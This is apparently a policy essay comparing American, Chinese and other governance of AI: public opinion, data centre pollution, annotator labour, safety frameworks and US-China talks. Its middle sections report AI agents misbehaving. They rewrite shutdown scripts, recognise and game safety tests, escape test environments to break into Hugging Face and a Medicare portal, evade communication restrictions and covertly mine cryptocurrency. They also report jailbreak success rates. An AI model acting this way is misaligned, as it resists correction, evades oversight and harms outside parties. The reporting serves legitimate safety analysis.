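The security argument conflicts with the argument about leads. If dangerous capabilities spread between countries within months, American rules cannot keep them from people who would misuse them for long while Chinese companies release similar models. Abiri could answer that rules at home still prevent accidents and misuse there, and that this fast spread gives every country a reason to want rules everywhere. That is a good case for an agreement, but it also implies that one country's restraint does little to prevent misuse.

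Abiri also attacks an extreme version of the opposing view, in which every month of extra speed is worth more than any reduction in risk. Few officials would go that far. Even the Action Plan included some testing, and Trump signed the June order despite having said that nothing should get in the way. A moderate opponent could accept cheap tests for the worst risks and oppose everything else. To answer that position, Abiri would need evidence about particular rules, such as how much more danger a 90-day review would catch than a 30-day review.

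### Public opinion and policy

If democracies respond more to their citizens, their AI rules should match what people want better than China's do. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, about 2,000 in each of seven countries, including China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals, which varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Each feature varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could isolate its effect.

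Across all countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. The table shows the results for the most relevant countries.

| | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Safety, but not statistically significant | Government | National |
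| **Germany** | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| **United Kingdom** | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| **United States** | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

In China, the preference for safety over innovation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.072, against the usual threshold of 0.05), so the result doesn't show that Chinese people are indifferent to safety. Support for regulating AI in general was among the highest in China, but this preference was one of the two weakest, along with India's. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in countries with growing AI industries and lower incomes put more weight on growth.

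They judge that the EU's approach comes closest to what people across the seven countries want and that the American approach is furthest away, even from the views of Americans. China's approach matches those preferences on government control but fits less well on the other two points. It fits the views of Chinese respondents better, as they prefer national rules and lean only slightly towards safety. The EU then ranks first, China second and the United States last, which does not support a simple link between democracy and responsiveness. The comparison can't rule one out either, because it covers only three governments and Germany is the only EU country in the survey.

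Any ranking based on the survey is rough. Respondents did not have to choose between safety and staying ahead of a rival, which is how American politicians present the choice. Policy can also match public opinion because a government shapes that opinion, and the Chinese government controls the media through which people learn about AI. Policies and opinions have both changed since December 2025. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI.

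In the survey, highly educated, well-paid professionals and managers preferred safety less strongly than other people did, which could help explain the American gap. Politicians, officials and AI executives mostly come from this group, in both democracies and autocracies. Elections can correct for that only if candidates compete on the issue, and until recently few American candidates talked about frontier AI. That changed in the 2026 midterms, when Senator Bernie Sanders said that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country. California had already acted in 2025. The Congress elected in those midterms will be the first to face voters' demands for AI rules with detailed bills already proposed.

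## 2023–2026: Environmental and labour costs of building AI

The AI industry already causes harms that are easy to count, whereas nobody can yet measure how much harm a loss of control over AI would do. Its data centres (buildings full of computers that train and run models) make noise and burn fuel, and neighbours breathe the exhaust without having chosen to, as people near smelters did. Developers also pay people to read violent text so that chatbots learn to avoid it.

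The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. It expected them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand, and its World Energy Outlook of November 2026 raised the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh. China accounted for a quarter of data centres' electricity use in 2024, second to the United States, according to Ye (2025), *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*.

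### American turbines, refusals and lawsuits

American grids often can't supply a large data centre for years, so some developers generate their own power. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, did this in Memphis, Tennessee. It announced its Colossus data centre in June 2024 and soon began installing gas turbines without an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the objectors, gives the dates in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The company applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. In April, aerial photographs showed 35, and thermal images showed more than 30 running. Hundreds of people came to a hearing, where every speaker opposed the permit, but the county granted it in July.

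A threat to sue had more effect than the hearing. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave formal notice that it intended to sue, and xAI then removed all the turbines except the 15. By then the turbines had run for months. Oil & Gas Watch reported that satellite data showed peak nitrogen dioxide near the site about 79% above earlier levels, although the law center's timeline gives an overall rise of 3%.

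xAI put the turbines for its second Memphis data centre just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's regulator told the company that turbines on trailers were "mobile" and needed no permit for up to 12 months. In January 2026 xAI applied to run 41 turbines there permanently. Nobody spoke in favour at the hearing, and the regulator approved the permit 55 days after the application. When the NAACP sued in April, it counted 27 turbines that had started without permits. By July regulators counted 69, as Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

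The federal government sided with xAI in the NAACP's lawsuit over the company's gas turbines in Mississippi. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that shutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official swore that xAI's model Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. On 19 October the judge refused to dismiss the suit. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department could end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October the judge ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources, which let the suit go ahead (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

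A company may find it profitable to run the turbines before the legal dispute is settled, even if it expects to lose. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt, so the first 239 MW of computers at Colossus 2 could bring in $6.5–8 million a day. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, and an order to switch the turbines off would hurt the company far more.

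Elsewhere, local objections have sometimes stopped projects. The mayor of Matthews, North Carolina, told Fortune (2026) that messages to the council ran "999 to one against" a data centre that would have paid for half the city's budget, and that anyone who voted for it would have lost office. A project in Hermantown, Minnesota, was on hold over its environmental review. Saline Township in Michigan rejected a $16 billion site for OpenAI and Oracle, but the developer sued, the township settled and construction began within months, according to an article reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

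In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 MW, partly by finding exemptions from environmental review and offering federal land. The order does little to explain what happened in Memphis, where xAI had installed its first turbines a year earlier and state and county regulators made the decisions on permits. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency stated that temporary turbines do need permits.

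### Coal, wind and efficiency limits in China

Coal supplies about 60% of China's electricity, and about 70% in the east, where most data centres were in 2025. Since 2022 a national programme called "east data, west computing" has steered new data centres towards western and northern regions with more wind and sun. *China Bets on Renewable Energy to Gain an AI Edge* (Liu 2026) describes wind, solar and batteries as a way to offer data centres cheaper and more reliable power, so the policy helps China compete in AI as well as reduce air pollution.

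Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, had attracted 84 data centre projects by the end of 2025. Its data services used 4 TWh in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global (2026). That is an average of about 920 MW across the city's data services, slightly less than the computers at Colossus 2 alone could draw by June.

China also limits data centres' power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is their total electricity use divided by the electricity their computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that nothing went to cooling or lighting. New very large projects must have a PUE of 1.25 or lower, and 1.2 or lower in the national hubs, according to Industry Asia Pacific. A site whose computers draw 221 MW would draw 265 MW in total at a PUE of 1.2 and 332 MW at 1.5. The United States has no such national limit for private data centres.

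Data centres in the hubs should also use at least 80% renewable electricity by 2030, but operators can meet the target by buying certificates, according to Uptime Institute. A data centre could therefore comply while running on coal power on a windless night. In August 2026 Inner Mongolia's environment department approved a new 600 MW coal unit in Ulanqab. Its decision, *关于内蒙古能源集团乌兰察布1×60万千瓦煤电扩建项目环境影响报告书的批复* (2026), limits dust to 10 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust, sulphur dioxide to 35 and nitrogen oxides to 50.

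These limits are strict for coal. A modern coal unit produces very roughly 3,000 cubic metres of exhaust per megawatt-hour, so the cap on nitrogen oxides works out at about 0.15 kg per megawatt-hour. The NAACP says the 27 Southaven turbines, with a capacity of 495 MW, could emit 1,700 tons a year, which is about 0.36 kg per megawatt-hour if they ran continuously. The coal unit would still emit more carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide. The cap is also only a legal limit, and a power plant's compliance can't be taken for granted, since Chinese mines kept false plans for inspectors.

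Chinese citizens can object to a project by commenting on its environmental report, asking for a hearing or challenging its approval in court, and registered environmental groups can sue polluters. But the law requires developers to consult the public only on projects that need a full environmental report, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. Street protests have sometimes succeeded, as in 2007, when demonstrations in Xiamen led officials to move a planned chemical plant to another city.

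Officials can also relax environmental rules for AI projects. In 2025 the environment bureau of Datong, in neighbouring Shanxi, approved power lines for a ByteDance computing centre that cross a protected ecological zone. The bureau's decision, *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复* (2025), explains that the locations of the substations at either end were already fixed. The developer budgeted 1.1% of the project's cost for environmental protection.

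### A Gulf autocracy

In May 2025 the Emirati company G42, OpenAI and other American firms announced a 1 GW data centre in Abu Dhabi, inside a 5 GW campus that would use nuclear, solar and gas power. They planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026, which left at most 19 months for construction and any remaining approvals.

The rulers of the United Arab Emirates don't face elections, and half of the national advisory council is appointed. Political parties and online calls for unauthorised protests are illegal. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who risk deportation. The partners' timetable doesn't show when a regulator approved the site or whether anyone objected. Silence from the neighbours would be weak evidence that they accept the site, because few of them could safely complain.

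### Two data centres compared

Colossus 2 and a campus in Ulanqab run by the Chinese company VNET were close in size at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI tracked both by satellite in *Colossus 2* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. It suspects that ByteDance uses the Chinese site.

| | Colossus 2, United States | VNET, China |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing power** | 239 MW, October 2025 | 221 MW, December 2025 |
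| **Time from clearing land** | Under 8 months, beside an existing building | 20 months |
| **Power source** | Gas turbines near the site | Not given; the region has coal, wind and solar |
| **Emissions limits** | Regulator exempted the first turbines | Not given; strict caps on a new coal unit in the same city |
| **Approval time** | 55 days for 41 turbines, with others already running | Not given |
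| **Objections** | Unanimous at the hearing, but the permit passed; lawsuit continues | None recorded by Epoch AI |

Envision, a wind turbine maker, registered another Ulanqab project, a planned 480 MW AI campus, with local officials in January 2025. *建设项目环境影响报告表* (2025), an environmental report on the campus's substation, shows that in late December the data centre's first phase had passed an expert review but did not yet have final approval. Work had not begun, and the report barred construction of the substation until that approval was granted. At Southaven, by contrast, the turbines came before the permit.

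Both the Envision data centre and its substation needed only the short form of environmental report, for which the law does not require public consultation. The village of Xiaobei is 123 metres from the planned substation, and consultants measured noise there at 51 decibels by day and 43 at night before construction. In Southaven, reporters have interviewed families whose children can't sleep because of the turbines, and the company can't keep these accounts out of the news when half the town opposes it. No comparable accounts from Xiaobei's residents are on record.

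Because half of the record is missing, a count of known complaints would make the American site look worse even if the Chinese one did more harm. An autocracy that hides small epidemics distorts death statistics in the same way. The construction times are more reliable, because Epoch AI worked from satellite images in both countries. They show that an autocracy does not always build faster. xAI built the American site more than twice as fast, largely because it reused a building and did not wait for the grid or for a permit.

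The objectors have also had limited influence. Americans in Memphis got about 20 turbines removed, but the company then built a larger plant in the neighbouring state, where the number of turbines more than doubled during the lawsuit. Democratic checks have worked there mainly by exposing the harm and stopping the federal government from ending the case.

### Data annotators

In January 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, a company with offices in Kenya, to label text to train a filter that would make ChatGPT less toxic. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour. They read descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture, and some told Time that the work had left them mentally scarred. Sama ended the work early, in February 2022.

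Kenya has competitive elections and courts that can rule against the powerful. Moderators who had removed violent posts for Facebook through the contractor Sama sued Facebook's owner, Meta, and in September 2024 a Kenyan appeal court let the case proceed. But annotators in Nairobi can't vote in the country where the developers are based, so sending this work to Kenya is comparable to offshoring pollution.

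China does most of its data annotation at home, often in poorer inland provinces. Press reports often put the pay at 3,000 to 5,000 yuan a month, or roughly $2.40 to $4 an hour for a forty-hour week. In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported that vocational schools were sending students to label data for low pay in internships required for graduation. Because these students did not freely accept the work, the harm to them is more clearly an externality than an adult's low wage is.

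Chinese annotators also have to read harmful material. The 2024 standard for generative AI requires companies to have people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen passages of training data for illegal and harmful content. The effect on these workers is much less clear than in Kenya, probably in large part because they can't organise as Kenyan workers can. Kenyan moderators voted to form a union in 2023, and doctors' diagnoses of post-traumatic stress in more than 140 of them became evidence in court, while China allows no independent unions. The stronger evidence of harm in Kenya therefore doesn't show that Chinese annotators suffer less.

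### Working hours in AI laboratories

On paper, Chinese law protects AI researchers better than American law does. It limits the standard week to 44 hours and overtime to 36 hours a month. Many technology companies nevertheless adopted "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. Even with two hours of breaks a day, that comes to about 70 hours of overtime a month, almost twice the limit. Programmers protested online in 2019, and in August 2021 China's highest court and its labour ministry declared the practice illegal, but enforcement has been patchy.

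American federal law sets no maximum working hours for adults. Employers must pay overtime after 40 hours a week, but most salaried professionals, including nearly all AI researchers, are exempt. In February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. That summer Wired reported that some AI start-ups in San Francisco were asking applicants to accept a 996 schedule (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week). Partly because they feared falling behind, American companies were copying a practice from China, where courts had already ruled it unlawful.

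Long hours are weaker evidence than turbine exhaust of how regime type affects willingness to accept externalities. AI researchers in both countries are scarce and well paid, and most could find another job, so their long hours resemble a known risk that a worker accepts for higher pay. Tired researchers may also make mistakes in safety work, and other people would suffer the consequences.

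## 2024–2026: Safety testing and disclosure of accidents by AI developers

Developers decide how much to test and what to publish, beyond the little that the law requires. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed the pledge. A safety framework sets out which dangers a company will test for, which results it would find intolerable and what it would do in response, including halting development.

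The American nonprofit METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that had published a safety plan by 2025. Nine of them were American, out of 11 American companies that had signed a pledge to publish one. None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, had done so. G42, from the autocratic United Arab Emirates, had published a plan, while Mistral, from democratic France, had not. G42 depends on American chips and partners, which may explain why it kept its promise.

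Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed domestic commitments in December 2024 that closely mirror the Seoul ones, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The industry renewed them in July 2025 without DeepSeek. That month the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing, published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The framework covers dangers such as strategic deception, which Chinese testers had mostly ignored until then, but it does not bind the companies that build most of China's leading models.

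### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, compares developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts, one of them from a Chinese institution, graded nine companies on 37 indicators using evidence up to early June 2026. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Developer | Country | Score | Published framework | Answered the survey |
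|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | United States | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| **OpenAI** | United States | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| **Google DeepMind** | United States | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| **Meta** | United States | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| **Z.ai** | China | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | China | 0.87 | No | No |
| **xAI** | United States | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| **DeepSeek** | China | 0.47 | No | No |
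| **Mistral** | France | 0.33 | No | No |

The American companies average 1.78 on the index and the Chinese ones 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between those averages, and a company under the strictest law on frontier AI has the lowest score. Ten of the index's indicators concern what a company shares, and the reviewers worked mostly from public documents, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would still score badly.

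The reviewers found that the leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is the clearest sign of a race to the bottom among developers, and it appears in the companies with the best grades. These companies compete with one another as well as with Chinese companies, so Chinese conduct need not be the cause.

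### Safety as compliance in Shanghai

The Asia Society, an American think tank, sent observers to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules rather than as a research priority of their own. The laboratories already found the rules burdensome, and loss of control over AI was largely absent from their priorities. People close to the regulators defined safety mainly as security and control of information.

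Several people at the conference blamed American chip controls for scarce testing. They argued that a laboratory short of computing power will skimp on testing, so the United States would sell China more chips if it cared about safety. The argument has some merit, because testing an agent on long tasks takes a lot of computing, but the speakers also had an obvious interest in getting the chips. A shortage of chips can't explain a missing safety framework, which takes only staff time to write. xAI had one of the world's largest data centres and still scored below two of the three Chinese companies.

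It is also unclear how severe China's chip shortage is. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 GW of export-restricted Nvidia chips reached China, about six times the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2 in October 2025. Those chips are spread over many companies, so a single laboratory could still be short.

Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more impressed. He thought Chinese attention to loss of control was beginning to grow, and described the Shanghai AI Lab as perhaps the country's most capable tester of frontier models. But the lab also trains its own models, and there is little public evidence that it can demand early access to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models.

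Some Chinese companies have since changed their safety practices. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot curbed the hacking abilities of its Kimi models, and ByteDance set up a new safety department, according to Concordia AI's newsletter in September and October 2026. American developers had started holding models back a few months earlier. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws unaided. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the new model suspended under export-control rules. The American government can therefore stop a model even without an AI law, at least when it sees a threat to national security.

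### Tests of the models themselves

Outsiders can test a model's behaviour even when its developer publishes nothing. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that scores models from 15 developers on the risk of cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. In its first results, from the third quarter of 2025, only models from two American companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on safeguards, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. All other developers, including Google, scored lower. By early 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving across the industry, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August Concordia AI reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold.

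The American government has also tested Chinese models. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, the most secure DeepSeek model they tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers weren't neutral, since the White House had ordered the evaluation as part of its plan to win the AI race, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to bias alone.

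The best recent evidence comes from China, where DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but had no say over the tests or the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and one from OpenAI. It found that the model was substantially safer than its predecessor and that its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. The model could help a person find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

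Its defences were much weaker. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, protections that an operator adds around a model, restored between 18 and 47 points. In one set of tests, the model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them without guardrails.

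Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes all these scores less reliable. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American models. Concordia AI often saw this awareness in its shutdown tests. A model that suspects a test might behave better because it is being watched, or worse because nothing real is at stake, so the 40% could be too high or too low.

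American companies have given outsiders more internal access than Chinese companies have. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. Concordia AI tested only a released DeepSeek model, through the same kind of interface that customers use. Open weights make Chinese models easy for outsiders to examine, but it is much harder for them to see what happens inside a Chinese laboratory before release.

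### Accidents at American companies

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment of a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says that hundreds of agents took part and were trying to find out how the evaluation graded them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and METR investigated it independently. Other cases then surfaced in which agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, or had attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

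OpenAI responded with a new system for disclosing incidents and published six cases in September. By 16 October the total was 19, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The company rated two of the last four as critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that none of the cases still to be disclosed was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

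In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". As with offshored pollution, the people affected could not vote in the country where the company is based.

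Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide anything.

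Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, CNN reported. Google announced on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026). Google's four-month delay in disclosure was much longer than the delay at Windscale but much shorter than at Kyshtym.

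Even Anthropic, the developer with the best grade, has not shown that its models are safe. The company claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In its October review, METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

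### Chinese accidents and who receives the reports

Little is known about comparable accidents in China. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by researchers working with Alibaba, describes the clearest case. During training, an agent opened a hidden connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. Alibaba's firewall detected the activity. The account takes up one passage of a long paper about building agents, and it attracted wide notice only months later.

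No Chinese developer has published a series of incident reports like OpenAI's, and Chinese developers publish few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run tests privately, and the count has no American baseline. The percentage also exaggerates the problem, because the 857 releases must include many small models and minor variants that no company would test at length.

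Incident-reporting rules explain only part of the difference in disclosure, because none of the main ones requires companies to tell the public about accidents.

| | Who receives reports | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | State emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| **European Union** | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | No general right to the reports |
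| **China** | Internet regulator and other authorities | 4 hours for serious network incidents, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | No general right to the reports |

China sets the shortest reporting deadlines, but its rules cover hacking, data leaks and network failures in general. They would probably cover an agent that attacked another company, but might not cover one that tampered with its own shutdown script in a laboratory. California's law explicitly covers loss of control that kills or injures somebody, and models that deceive their developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and may have fallen outside both definitions. Reporting to the federal government is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore published most of their cases without a clear legal requirement to do so.

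The developers had other reasons to disclose the accidents. Hugging Face could speak publicly about the attack on its systems, outside researchers traced further cases, and reporters and a foreign government were asking questions. A Chinese company that suffered a similar attack might tell only the regulator, particularly if the attacker had state backing. If DeepSeek had an accident, the state would be investigating a company that, according to Graylin, it now partly owns.

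### Safety or visibility

The incident count is almost useless for comparing safety because Chinese cases are less likely to become public. Known complaints are a poor way to compare data centres for the same reason. The missing frameworks and weak resistance to jailbreaks are better evidence of a real gap because outsiders can check both. But these differences are tied to individual companies at least as closely as to regime type, as xAI and Mistral show.

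Open weights account for some of the gap in safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model after an accident. DeepSeek cannot do any of this for downloaded copies of its model, and it may never hear about accidents involving them. Graylin reports that most leading Chinese developers chose open weights for commercial reasons. An American company that did the same would face the same problem. Weak restrictions also have some benefits. When Hugging Face was under attack, an American model refused to help with its defence, so the company used China's GLM-5.2 instead.

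Chinese models may also have had fewer serious accidents because they are less capable. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that they could end up as much as nine months behind. Most of OpenAI's published cases date from May and June 2026, so with a nine-month lag Chinese agents would reach the same level of ability around February or March 2027. If break-ins by Chinese agents begin then, the victims will probably be the first to reveal them, especially victims abroad, whom Chinese censors cannot silence.

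## 2023–2026: Talks and agreements on AI between rival states

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer system by accident, the victim may take it for a deliberate attack, and between rival governments that mistake could start a crisis. The agreement commits neither side to much, but it is the most concrete result of three years of talks on AI between democracies and autocracies.

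### Declarations and first talks, 2023–2025

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to cooperate on research and testing but made no binding commitments. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work out the point at which a model's risks become severe. China attended but did not sign the agreement.

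A week before the Seoul summit, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on chips. They issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration never held a second round. In November 2024, however, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides gave up little, since neither was known to want a machine to decide. Neither can check the other's compliance, because no state lets a rival examine its nuclear command system.

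About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The declaration contained little about catastrophic risk, so the refusals are weak evidence that the two democracies were indifferent to safety or less committed to it than China.

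The American position hardened at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue. A month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the United States voted against the panel's list of experts, which passed by 117 votes to 2.

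China has taken the opposite line and favours negotiating through the UN. In July 2025, three days after Trump published his AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. It calls for common ways of testing for risk, sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies, with the UN as the main forum, and promises poorer countries help with computing power. Li also proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. None of these proposals limits what Chinese laboratories may build. The UN also suits China because many member states use Chinese open-weight models and resent American control of chips. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry repeated its preference for the UN after the September 2026 agreement, but said it would also keep talking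 to Washington.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. Chow reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that they agreed to launch new talks on AI safety, but Lim and Kok report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that they discussed the idea without formalising it. Relations then got worse. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by training on their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

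Twelve days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the discussion as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). American export controls on chips were not up for negotiation (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), which made agreement easier but left out the issue that matters most to China.

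On the morning of the Washington summit, 24 September, Trump expected no new guardrails. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi, by contrast, used the summit to urge safeguards. Two days later both governments had published summaries of what they had agreed, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They contain two promises about AI:

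- a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November ("by November" in the American text);
- a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text used "AI".

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody has announced what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel or what a government must do after an alert. The break-in at Hugging Face, the breach of Australia's Medicare portal and the agent that mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba's chips show why the threshold for an alert matters. None directly affected the other country in the agreement, so either government could reasonably have kept quiet about them. Yet all three incidents showed how an agent could escape its limits, which is what the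 other side would most need to know.

Governments wrote a better notification agreement five months after Chernobyl, when members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It applies to releases of radiation that could cross a border and affect another state's safety, and it lists the facts to report, such as the time, place and likely cause. But states can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

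### The missing November round

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed agreeing on levels of risk, then settling which incidents to report, how quickly, and the consequences for a side that fails to report. It also called for a larger role for other countries. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave a list that included assessing advanced models before deployment and keeping humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The Chinese list is more specific about reporting incidents, while the American list would reach further into how companies develop AI.

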